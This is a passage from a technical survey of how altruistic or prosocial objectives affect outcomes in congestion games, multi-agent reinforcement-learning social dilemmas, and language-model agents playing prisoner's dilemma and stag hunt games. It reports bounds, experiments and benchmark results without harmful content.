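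If all three take their short routes, each spends 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If all three take the detour, each main road carries two drivers and each side street one, so each driver spends 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, for a total of 27. A driver who alone switches to the short route joins two others on its main road and one on its side street, and spends 6 + 2 = 8 minutes. One of the others then spends 10 minutes and the third still spends 9, so the total stays at 27. A selfish driver would therefore switch to save a minute, but a driver who counts everyone's time equally has no reason to.

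The worst case is therefore three times the best total. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the price of anarchy, (5 + 4γ)/(2 + γ), rises from 2.5 to 3, while the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + γ). *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) gives more precise figures for the best equilibrium. As the weight α on others rises from 0 to 1/2, the price of stability falls from about 1.58 to 1, a slightly larger change than the rise in the price of anarchy. At α = 1, where players ignore their own costs, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

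In a third class, valid utility games, altruism makes no difference to the worst case. Players choose resources, and welfare depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen. Additional resources bring diminishing returns, and each player earns at least what it adds to welfare. The price of anarchy is 2 at every altruism level, even when some players are more altruistic than others.

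An example with two sites shows why concern may not help. Ann can serve either site, and Bob can serve the first site or do nothing. Welfare is the number of sites served. If Ann serves the first site and Bob does nothing, welfare is 1. If Ann moved to the second site and Bob served the first, welfare would be 2. But Ann moving alone would benefit no one, and Bob would gain nothing by joining her at the first site, so neither has a reason to move first, however much they care about each other.

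The table puts the bounds side by side. The cost-sharing rows are for ten players.

| Game | Measure | Formula | γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cost sharing | Price of anarchy | n/(1 − γ) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Fair cost sharing | Price of stability, at most | (1 − γ)Hₙ + γ | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Linear congestion | Price of anarchy | (5 + 4γ)/(2 + γ) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
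| Linear congestion | Price of stability, at most | 2/(1 + γ) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Valid utility games | Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Single-resource congestion | Price of anarchy, no randomising | 4/(3 + γ) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the price-of-anarchy bounds for cost sharing, linear congestion and valid utility games also hold for players who never settle on an equilibrium. The condition is that, over many rounds, no player would have done noticeably better by its own objective if it had always made the same choice. Some learning algorithms guarantee this. The bounds therefore limit how badly altruistic players using these algorithms can do on average, but they do not show how often players come close to that worst case.

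### Altruists among selfish players

When only some drivers are altruistic, total delay can be worse than if all were selfish. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies traffic in which each driver has a negligible effect. In this model, traffic is optimal if everyone is altruistic, because total delay is a convex function of how traffic divides among the routes, so small individual moves can't get stuck at a division that is worse than the best one.

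Suppose half of the drivers are altruists, who can use either a shared road or a quiet road that always takes 39 minutes. The other half are selfish and can use either the shared road or a bypass that always takes 20 minutes. The delay on the shared road is proportional to traffic and reaches 20 minutes when half of all drivers use it.

If all the drivers were selfish, the first half would take the shared road and the second half the bypass, and everyone would travel for 20 minutes. If the first half are altruists, each counts the 20 minutes of total delay it would cause others on the shared road. It therefore treats that road as a 40-minute trip and takes the quiet road, which takes 39. Selfish drivers then move from the bypass to the shared road until it takes 20 minutes again. They still travel for 20 minutes, so nobody gains, and the average trip rises from 20 minutes to 29.5.

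This is close to the worst possible case for linear delays on the networks Brown studies, which can be built by joining roads end to end or side by side. On these networks, a mix of altruists and selfish drivers can cause up to 1.5 times the delay of selfish drivers alone, and the harm is greatest when the two groups are equal in size. Selfish drivers alone cause at most 4/3 times the best possible delay. If delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, the first limit rises from 1.5 to 3 and the second from 4/3 to about 2.15. Tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause can do the same harm if some drivers ignore them.

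The three-road example has only one equilibrium with or without concern for others, so concern doesn't add a second, worse one. The altruists give up time to make room on the shared road, and selfish drivers fill that room. This depends on the two groups having access to different roads. If altruists could use the bypass, they would never take the quiet road.

*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that, on series-parallel networks, a larger share of altruists never increases total delay if altruistic and selfish drivers can use the same routes and every route that the roads make possible is open. The second condition rules out Braess's paradox, in which opening an extra road makes everyone's trip longer.

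In games with a finite number of players, the effect of a mixed group also depends on the kind of game. In single-resource congestion games with linear delays, Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction f of the players count everyone equally and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2f)/(3 − f), which falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 with half. For general linear congestion games, they prove only that the price of anarchy is at most 7 for a mix of fully altruistic and selfish players. The true figure may be lower, because *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* also could not find an example that matches the upper bound for players with unequal levels of altruism.

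*Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) reports that, with some delay functions, games that mix pure altruists and pure egoists have no Nash equilibrium, and so no stable outcome to measure, even if each player picks a single resource from the same list. Such single-resource games always have a Nash equilibrium when delays are convex, meaning that each additional user adds at least as much delay as the one before.

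Hill and colleagues find a similar danger in large populations that play games with payoffs R, S, T and P. Their altruists choose whichever action raises total welfare, given what everyone else is doing. Altruists can make things worse only if there are enough of them and R + P exceeds S + T, which means that cooperating adds more to total welfare when others cooperate too.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. If everyone defects, the average payoff is 20. As the share of cooperators rises, the average falls to about 16 at 47 per cent and returns to 20 only at about 94 per cent. Above 47 per cent, one more cooperator raises the average, so each altruist prefers to cooperate.

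Hill and colleagues measure the harm at the bottom of this curve, where the average payoff is 20 per cent lower than with selfish players. A population would be unlikely to stay there, because any small change in the number of cooperators would give altruists a reason to move away. A more robust equilibrium is nearly as bad. If 60 per cent of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average payoff is about 16.3. A single altruist who switched to defecting would lower it further, even though it would rise to 20 if everyone defected.

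### Moving as a group

Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, attribute much of the remaining loss to agents deciding individually. They report that the best objective a designer could give such agents in linear congestion games guarantees a price of anarchy of about 2.012. This is better than 2.5 for selfish agents or 3 for altruists, but still far from the optimum of 1.

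They instead let any group of up to k altruists change their choices together to lower the total cost. An outcome is then stable only if no such group can improve it. The outcome with the lowest total cost is always stable, so a stable outcome always exists. For the four kinds of delay function they did calculations for, the worst stable outcome improves as k grows.

In the three-driver example, one driver who returns to the short route leaves the total at 27, but two who return together break up the traffic jam and lower it to 21. Cost-sharing games can require a much larger group. If nine of the ten players left the old facility together, the tenth would still need it, and the total cost would rise by 1. The total cost would fall only if all ten moved together.

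## Telling which problem a learning environment poses

Calculating the thresholds for greed, fear and belief requires R, S, T and P, which most environments for learning agents don't specify. Agents move around a grid for a thousand steps or more, and no single move counts as cooperating or defecting. To find out whether such an environment contains an incentive conflict or a coordination problem, researchers have to train agents and measure the rewards from different ways of behaving.

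### From policies to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2017. It treats an entire policy as a single choice, which reduces a game of many steps to a table of four payoffs. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other agent for a while. Agents trained with plenty of apples and short removals seldom fired, so their policies served as the cooperators. Agents trained with few apples and long removals fired often and served as the defectors. The researchers then paired these policies in every combination and averaged the points to estimate R, S, T and P.

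Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, where both greed and fear give agents a reason to attack. Greed is a reason because an agent that removes its rival has all the apples to itself. Fear is a reason because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no apples, while two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

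In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each wolf near the capture receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or Chicken, depending on the size of that bonus and how near a wolf had to be, so a game's name and rules are not enough to classify it.

Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if a table built in this way meets their conditions for a social dilemma. An agent can fire its beam a little or a lot, so the label depends on where researchers draw the line between cooperative and defecting policies.

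The table also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone.

### Schelling diagrams

With seven agents and two policies, a full payoff table would need 128 cells. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. One line shows what an agent earns by cooperating and another shows what it earns by defecting, each plotted against the number of other agents who cooperate. Fear means that defecting earns more when few others cooperate, and greed means that it earns more when most do.

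For two players, each line has only two points. The table gives those points for three earlier games. It also gives the pattern that would indicate the same problem in a larger group, assuming welfare is highest when everyone cooperates.

| Game | Cooperating earns, with 0 and 1 other cooperators | Defecting earns | Pattern in a larger group | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0, 3 | 1, 4 | defecting always earns more | incentive conflict |
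| Stag hunt | −2, 2 | 1, 1 | cooperating earns more once enough others cooperate | possible coordination failure |
| Chicken | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | cooperating earns more only while few others cooperate | incentive conflict, and a dispute over who cooperates |

To draw the lines, researchers need both cooperating and defecting policies. Hughes and colleagues produced them by changing the rules for some agents. In their Harvest game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so they stopped the cooperators from picking where apples were sparse. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, so they took away the defectors' ability to clean. Willis and colleagues instead trained agents with and without shared rewards and used the resulting policies.

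A Schelling diagram compares only the policies researchers include in it. Even if cooperating earns more reward than defecting throughout the diagram, an agent might still gain from a third policy that nobody trained, so the diagram is better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out.

### Raising the shared reward in steps

A diagram for selfish agents doesn't show how much concern for others would be enough. Reweighting the measured rewards gives an estimate, but agents with a new objective may also learn new policies. Willis and colleagues therefore retrained the agents at each level of sharing in their 2025 experiments to estimate the self-interest level, which they had previously calculated for games with known payoffs.

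The experiments used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Commons Harvest and Clean Up have seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms has five. Each agent learned with its own PPO network, and each experiment ran with five random seeds. Training began with one agent and no sharing, and the other agents joined one at a time.

In Commons Harvest, apples grow back as long as at least one remains in the patch. Groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive in all five runs, but performance collapsed in groups of five to seven. The agent that picks the last apple gets all of its value but shares the loss of the patch with the whole group, so it bears less of the damage in a larger group.

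Starting from the collapsed groups, Willis and colleagues reduced in nine steps the share of reward that each agent kept, from an exchange rate of 20:1 to 1:1. Agents trained for 9,000 episodes at each step and carried their policies into the next. The researchers reasoned that if even these selfish policies became cooperative, there was probably no bad equilibrium left for agents to get stuck in.

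| Own reward : another agent's | Share kept | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They took the self-interest level to be the largest share at which the total was not significantly worse than the best total. That level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up.

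The difference between the two environments is less certain than the ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the total at a share of 0.29 was worse than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant because the cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that more seeds or longer training might change the results slightly.

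The method also measures cooperation against the best total that these learners reached, which may be well below the best possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared all rewards equally had no incentive conflict, but they got in each other's way and earned less in total than one agent had earned alone. They would all have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

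### Evidence of two stable outcomes

Willis and colleagues then repeated the experiment from a more neutral starting point. They put together seven policies that had each learned the game alone, and so had neither cooperated with other agents nor exploited them. Without reward sharing, the policies did not reach a cooperative outcome. They did when agents shared rewards at the self-interest level, and also, more slowly, when each agent kept slightly more of its own reward than that.

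At roughly the same level of sharing, neutral agents learned to cooperate, while agents with selfish habits often stayed selfish. We would expect this if both outcomes were stable at that level, as in the dilemmas where greed disappears at a lower weight than fear.

The evidence is indirect, since learning can also be slow for reasons unrelated to equilibria. At a share of 0.33 in Commons Harvest, the five selfish-start runs had a mean total of 295 with a standard deviation of 171, which suggests that some groups had already recovered. The others might have recovered too with more training. A more direct test would measure the Schelling diagram at that level of sharing and check whether its lines cross.

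### Two cleaners at once

Willis and colleagues' Schelling diagram for Commons Harvest looks like a seven-player prisoner's dilemma. Each additional cooperator raises the total reward, but an agent always earns more by defecting. Clean Up also meets their definition of a social dilemma, but its total reward jumps when a second agent cooperates. The river gets dirty faster than one agent can clean it, so a lone cleaner achieves little.

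A simplified version shows how this puts a coordination problem inside a public goods problem. Suppose an agent gives up 2 apples by cleaning, and everyone gets 1 extra apple if at least two of the seven agents clean. Two cleaners raise the group's total by 3 apples, but a selfish agent never cleans, because it would give up 2 apples to gain at most 1. Now suppose agents value each other's rewards. If one agent already cleans, a second brings 1 apple to itself and 6 to the others, so joining is worthwhile once it values each of the others' apples at more than a sixth of its own. If nobody else cleans, an agent that cleans gives up 2 apples and helps no one, so "nobody cleans" remains an equilibrium however much agents value each other's rewards.

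Real agents may escape this trap if they clean often enough while exploring. Willis and colleagues made that easier by starting from a policy that could already clean. Before they introduced sharing, three agents in one recorded group cleaned at the start of an episode and then left to pick apples, returning only when the apples ran out. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the others' rewards.

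### A payoff the agents overlooked

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. An agent gets only 0.4 from eating a green mushroom, compared with 1 from a red one, so this looks like a public goods problem.

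The Schelling diagram, however, showed that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policy even if they cared only about themselves, and that total reward was highest when one of the five defected. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later, when others eat the new ones.

Agents that began training in a group of five ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones arrived many steps later and through other agents' actions. Any one of them would have gained by switching, so they weren't at a Nash equilibrium. The earlier argument that settled learners must be at an equilibrium relies on each agent noticing every gain open to it, and these agents did not. They failed to learn what was good for them, which is a different problem from an incentive conflict or a coordination failure.

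Adding agents one at a time solved the problem. A green mushroom gives a lone agent a reward of 2 and each agent in a pair a reward of 1, so agents had a reason to eat green mushrooms before the group grew. They had learned the better policy before sharing began. Willis and colleagues suggest that sharing then made it harder for an agent to find its own best strategy.

Sharing might still help agents that haven't learned to eat green mushrooms. If each agent keeps 0.3 of its reward, it values a red mushroom at 0.3, a green one at 0.4 and a blue one at 0.525, even before new mushrooms grow. The experiment couldn't test this because sharing began too late. Still, this possibility means that a rise in welfare after adding a prosocial reward doesn't prove that the agents' interests conflicted.

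### Inequity aversion as an early warning

Temporal credit assignment is the difficulty of linking an action to its delayed results. Hughes and colleagues designed their agents partly to get around this difficulty. They adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, in which agents dislike earning more or less than others. Because rewards in a grid game arrive at different times, their agents compare running totals of rewards in which older rewards gradually count for less.

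Groups of five selfish agents did badly in both Clean Up and Harvest. In Clean Up, agents that disliked being ahead did much better, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. In Harvest, the same agents improved only a little, but disliking being behind helped a lot, even when only one of the five disliked it. That agent fined those who picked too many apples. The fines preserved the apples, but each one took 1 reward from the agent and 50 from its target, so the group lost a great deal of reward.

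Inequity aversion helped partly because it acted quickly. An agent that picks too many apples normally suffers much later, when the apples run out, but inequity aversion penalises it, or leads to a fine, soon after it overpicks. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality, it stopped helping.

Their model of short-term payoffs also fits the earlier result that inequity aversion can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If agents dislike being ahead, cooperating is their best choice only when enough others cooperate too. Hughes and colleagues argue that early training produces several cooperators by chance in Clean Up but not in Harvest. They also found that agents who dislike being ahead are easy to exploit, so nearly everyone in the group has to share that dislike.

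Inequity aversion has another weakness when agents differ in what they can earn. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that fairness-based methods then wrongly encourage defection by pushing agents towards equal rewards. Their method instead measures fairness relative to the range of rewards open to each agent, and they report that cooperation emerges faster than with existing methods.

### Similar names, different games

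The two games called Harvest in this literature pose different problems. Peysakhovich and Lerer's version is a stag hunt, in which waiting together is an equilibrium. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest and in Commons Harvest, restraint leaves apples for others to take. So a result showing that one prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to wait in the stag hunt doesn't carry over to the commons games.

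The usual categories of social dilemma don't show which problem an environment poses either. Hughes and colleagues and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) both divide social dilemmas into public goods, where agents must give something up to provide a shared benefit, and commons, where they must refrain from using up a shared resource. These categories describe what cooperating involves, but not whether cooperation is stable once everyone cooperates.

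Experiments can use different versions of the same environment, so a self-interest level estimated for one version may not hold for another. Willis and colleagues ran Commons Harvest for 2,000 steps per episode, while Mohamed and colleagues ran it for 1,000, which gave agents half as long to benefit from restraint. Hughes and colleagues let agents in Clean Up fine each other.

### What full sharing costs

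If each of seven agents receives the group's average reward, no agent gains at the group's expense. But an agent may learn to be lazy, because it gets rewarded when the others do well even if it does nothing.

The exchange rate strongly affects how much of the signal an agent controls. Suppose the seven agents' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount. An agent's own reward then accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in what it receives under full sharing, and 51 per cent at an exchange rate of 5:2. In practice an agent's actions also affect the others' rewards, which is the reason for sharing, but those effects are usually harder to detect.

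Willis and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When training started from neutral policies, agents at the self-interest level did better than agents with a full team reward in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. When training started from selfish policies, one of the five Clean Up groups became unstable when agents kept very little of their own reward. Willis and colleagues recommend the self-interest level because it is enough to make agents cooperate and leaves them the clearest possible signal about their own actions.

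### Mixed objectives

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested mixed objectives more systematically. They divided six agents in Clean Up into three teams of two. Each agent's objective, which they call its credo, is a weighted combination of its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. They tried 21 combinations of weights, with eight runs each. The table shows four of these combinations, with the weights converted to exchange rates.

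| Weight on self, team, group | Own reward : teammate's : each other agent's | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 5 : 2 : 2 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 7 : 3 : 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 3 : 2 : 0 | 299.4 |

Fully selfish agents did worst, but a little self-interest raised the reward by 33 per cent over full sharing. Agents that shared mainly with one teammate did nearly as well. The best setting without teams had an exchange rate of 5:2, close to the 2:1 that Willis and colleagues found in their seven-agent version. The agreement is encouraging, but Radke and colleagues changed the weights in steps of 0.2, so the next setting without teams was already 5:1. Picking the best of 21 settings also tends to exaggerate the gain, but four of the top five put a high weight on the team, so the advantage of sharing within small groups is unlikely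 to be luck.

In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. With a little self-interest, two cleaned and four picked. Agents that share all rewards have identical goals, so an incentive conflict can't explain the poor division of labour. If one surplus cleaner could have raised the total by switching to picking apples, the agents had overlooked a gain, as the mushroom eaters did. If the total would have risen only when two switched together, it was a coordination failure. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. Radke and colleagues suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward.

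Agents can also learn to cooperate when their incentives favor defection. In another experiment, Radke and colleagues had 25 agents in five teams play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Agents that cared only about their team's reward had an incentive to defect in eight of nine settings, yet they learned to cooperate in five. In one setting examined closely, nearly all of them cooperated even with outsiders. The researchers suggest that the rewards from cooperating with teammates also made agents more cooperative with outsiders. Cooperation among trained agents does not prove that an environment is free of conflict, so it is still worth measuring what a defector would earn.

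Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can learn poorly from a purely shared reward even when there is no social dilemma. In one task, four predators had to surround a prey. In another, four agents had to play notes that formed valid chords. Each agent received a shared reward for the task plus a private reward for acting in its own preferred style. Predators trained on the best mix, with between 9 and 35 per cent of the weight on the shared reward, caught the prey more than twice as fast as the strongest baseline. In the chord task, agents trained on the best mix scored over three times as high as those trained on the shared reward alone.

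These private rewards did not create a prisoner's dilemma. Three of the four preferred styles were already effective ways to catch prey, so a private reward could teach an agent something useful about the task. However, an intermediate mix of private and shared rewards also did better than the shared reward alone when the preferred style was random movement. The study supports the view that individual feedback helps learning, but it can't show how much self-interest a group with conflicting interests can tolerate.

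Comparing only selfish agents with fully sharing ones misses the levels of sharing in between, which may work best. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) varies the level of altruism in Clean Up and adds a fairness objective. Changing the weights in an objective also changes the size of the rewards an agent learns from, which can itself affect learning. Mohamed and colleagues therefore train a control agent that receives a rescaled version of its own reward and no information about anyone else's. If the control does as well as the prosocial agents, concern for others didn't cause the improvement.

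## Language-model agents in both kinds of game

The agents in earlier sections started with no knowledge of the game and learned from a numerical reward. A language model was probably trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in most experiments it chooses its moves from a written description of the game without learning anything further. Nobody has set its prosocial weight, so researchers have to infer from its choices whether it takes its partner's reward into account, expects its partner to cooperate, or follows the wording of the prompt.

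### Results by game

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. The stories are two-player games that GPT-5.1 created from the multi-party risks in a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. In one, an executive decides whether to delay a system that will manage power grids until the safety work is finished or to rush it out, while a competitor faces the same choice. The model reads each side's version of the story separately and picks an action for each. The game lasts one round, and the two sides can't exchange messages.

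Cobben and colleagues report how often the two choices gave the highest total payoff and how often they formed an equilibrium. The split below comes from those figures, averaged over all the models.

| Game | Best outcome | Another equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 32% (both defect) | 21% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 19% (both forage) | 24% |
| Chicken | 77% (both swerve) | 13% (one swerves) | 10% |
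| Battle of the Sexes | 47% | 2% | 51% |
| Two equally good ways to match | 80% | – | 20% |

(The last column includes refusals and unreadable answers. In a third of the Chicken stories, one driver swerving gives the same total as both swerving.)

The models fail differently in the two kinds of game. In the dilemma, the most common failure is mutual defection, which the incentives favour. In the stag hunt, mismatches are slightly more common than foraging together, as we would expect when two players choose once and can't learn from each other.

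In Battle of the Sexes, two copies of the same model often both insist on their own favourite. Pairing different models raises success by about 6 points in that game, but lowers it by 13 points in the dilemma and 7 in the stag hunt. The models did better in the game with two equally good ways to match, partly because they chose the option listed first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, success in a version with explicit payoffs fell by about 10 points.

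### Prosocial, trusting or following the wording

The averages hide large differences between models. Cobben and colleagues also gave 14 of the models the bare payoff tables, with the actions labelled A and B. The table shows how often both players cooperated or hunted.

| Model | Dilemma, story | Dilemma, numbers only | Stag hunt, story | Stag hunt, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
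| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 84% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 0% | 85% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% | 26% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 20% | 37% |

Across the 15 models, mutual cooperation in the dilemma stories and mutual hunting in the stag hunt stories correlate at about 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash, however, mostly defected in the dilemma and hunted in the stag hunt, as a selfish player who trusts its partner would.

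In the stories, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in nearly every dilemma but hunted less reliably, as a prosocial player who doubts its partner would. GPT-5.1 wrote the stag hunts under instructions that made foraging together better for a player than foraging while the other hunts, so P exceeds T, unlike in a generalised stag hunt. Suppose R = 8, P = 5, T = 4 and S = 0. A selfish player should hunt if its partner is at least 56 per cent likely to hunt. For a player who weighs both payoffs equally, the threshold is 33 per cent. But no prosocial weight makes it worthwhile to hunt when the partner is known to forage, because hunting alone leaves both players worse off than foraging together.

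The numbers-only results are hard to reconcile with a prosocial objective. In every one of these dilemmas, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, so a player who weighs both payoffs equally would never exploit a cooperator. Yet almost all cooperation disappeared without the story, and only two of the 14 models, GPT-4o (29 per cent) and Llama 3.3 70B, still cooperated. With only the numbers, Claude Opus 4.5 played like a selfish agent that trusts its partner.

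The stories involve patients, workers and civilians whose welfare the two players' payoffs may not include. A model that cared about these people would have a reason to cooperate that disappears when the story is removed. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed weight on the partner's payoff, which is what a prosocial reward adds, but not against concern for outsiders.

Recognition of famous games explains less of the models' behaviour than one might suspect. When Cobben and colleagues had the models classify the games, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 11 per cent. Yet Llama cooperated in 77 per cent of the dilemma stories and Gemini in 18 per cent, so a model can cooperate without knowing which game it is in. Defection is the textbook answer, so recognition may even encourage it. Adding explicit payoffs to the dilemma and Chicken stories made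 the best outcome about 11 percentage points less common on average.

The researchers also had another model label the reasoning of four of the models. When the pair reached the best outcome, references to total welfare were 21 points more common and reasoning about one's own payoff was 27 points less common. This is weak evidence about motives, because a model may produce reasoning that fits an action the story has already made attractive.

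Multiplying every payoff by the same factor is a purer test of wording. It leaves the greed, fear and belief thresholds unchanged, so neither a selfish agent nor one with a fixed prosocial weight should behave differently. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation nevertheless changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models.

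The language of the prompt also changed how strongly models reacted to the payoff scale, perhaps partly because the Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative". Han and colleagues note that their prediction of no change applies only to an agent that cares about nothing but the stated penalties. Even so, a cooperation rate measured at one scale and in one language is poor evidence of a stable objective.

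The models in both studies gave advice or played in short, artificial situations. Those in the story benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Telling a player what its partner will do

In theory, assuring an agent that its partner will cooperate should help in a stag hunt, because it removes the fear that the partner will defect. The same assurance should have no effect in a one-shot dilemma and do harm in Chicken.

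Cobben and colleagues tested five interventions on six models by adding a sentence or two to each story. In one, the player received a message that the other side intended to take the cooperative action. In another, a contract committed the other side to that action. The other three were a mediator's recommendation to the player, a penalty for deviating, and a payment for cooperating.

As predicted, crashes in Chicken rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Each player learned that the other would swerve, so both often drove on.

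Across all the games, the mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent, while contracts added only 3 points. But the mediator recommended the action the researchers wanted and described it as the best balance between the player's interests and the stability of the system. The gain may therefore reflect a readiness to follow advice from an authority. In a deployed system, someone would still have to work out which action to recommend, and both players would need to trust the source.

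### Messages in a stag hunt

In those tests the researchers wrote the messages, but Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let the players send their own. Four models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek) played a four-player stag hunt, with or without one-word messages beforehand.

| Group | Players who cooperated, no messages | With one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
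| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same family | 52.2% | 100% |

The effect is large because the mixed group never cooperated without messages. When tested separately, GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

In the running stag hunt (R = 2, T = P = 1, S = −2), a message can work even though it is not binding and sending it does not change the payoffs. A forager gets 1 whether or not the partner hunts, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt. A player who does mean to hunt wants the partner to know. In the running dilemma, a defector gets 4 instead of 1 if the partner believes its promise to cooperate, so the partner has good reason to ignore the promise.

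Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send messages in a ten-round public goods game where four players could pay to punish each other. When the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Contributions increase the group's total, so the loss must have come from punishment. They report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

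With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and the average payoff from 458 to 480. Madmoun and Lahlou call this a high-stakes version, but the higher multiplier also removes the incentive conflict. With four players, a contributor gets its whole token back, whereas at a multiplier of 1.6 it loses 0.6 of the token. Messages brought the group to the best outcome only where no player lost by cooperating, as we would expect if messages change beliefs but not incentives.

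### When reports are unreliable

Messages should help only as long as players can believe them. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied repeated stag hunts among copies of the same model, using seven models in turn. In their main setting, hunters got 4 each if at least three of the five agents hunted and nothing otherwise, while foragers always got 2. An agent should hunt if it thinks each of the others is at least 39 per cent likely to hunt.

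The agents chose in sequence, and each saw the choices reported before its own. A program secretly reversed the reports of some agents, replacing "stag" with "hare" or the other way round. It also reversed those agents' actions, so an agent that had chosen to hunt foraged instead.

| Agents reversed | Hunts that succeeded | Hunts that would have succeeded on the agents' own choices |
|---|---|---|
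| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 12% | 78% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the program reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose to hunt and the program reverses four of those choices, only one hunts. The agents themselves became only somewhat more cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of false reports would require reversing what the other agents see without changing the action.

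Some evidence suggests that the reports influenced choices. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to hunt if all the earlier reports were "stag" than if none were. Comparing the share of hunters reported so far with the belief threshold predicted 83 per cent of the unreversed agents' choices, but only about 62 per cent for the smallest Llama model. These agents behave like the belief learners in the stag hunt sections, but they may not compute a threshold.

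The experiment also provides little evidence about what agents do when left to their own goals, because their instructions were to help the group reach the best equilibrium. The five-agent groups were never tested with every report accurate, so it is unclear how much one reversed agent in five had already changed behaviour.

### A selfish agent that teaches its partner to hunt

The language models discussed so far did not learn from their rewards. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairs of copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 20-round repeated games. Their stag hunt has the same payoffs as that of Willis and colleagues (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), so a selfish agent should hunt if its partner is more than 50% likely to hunt.

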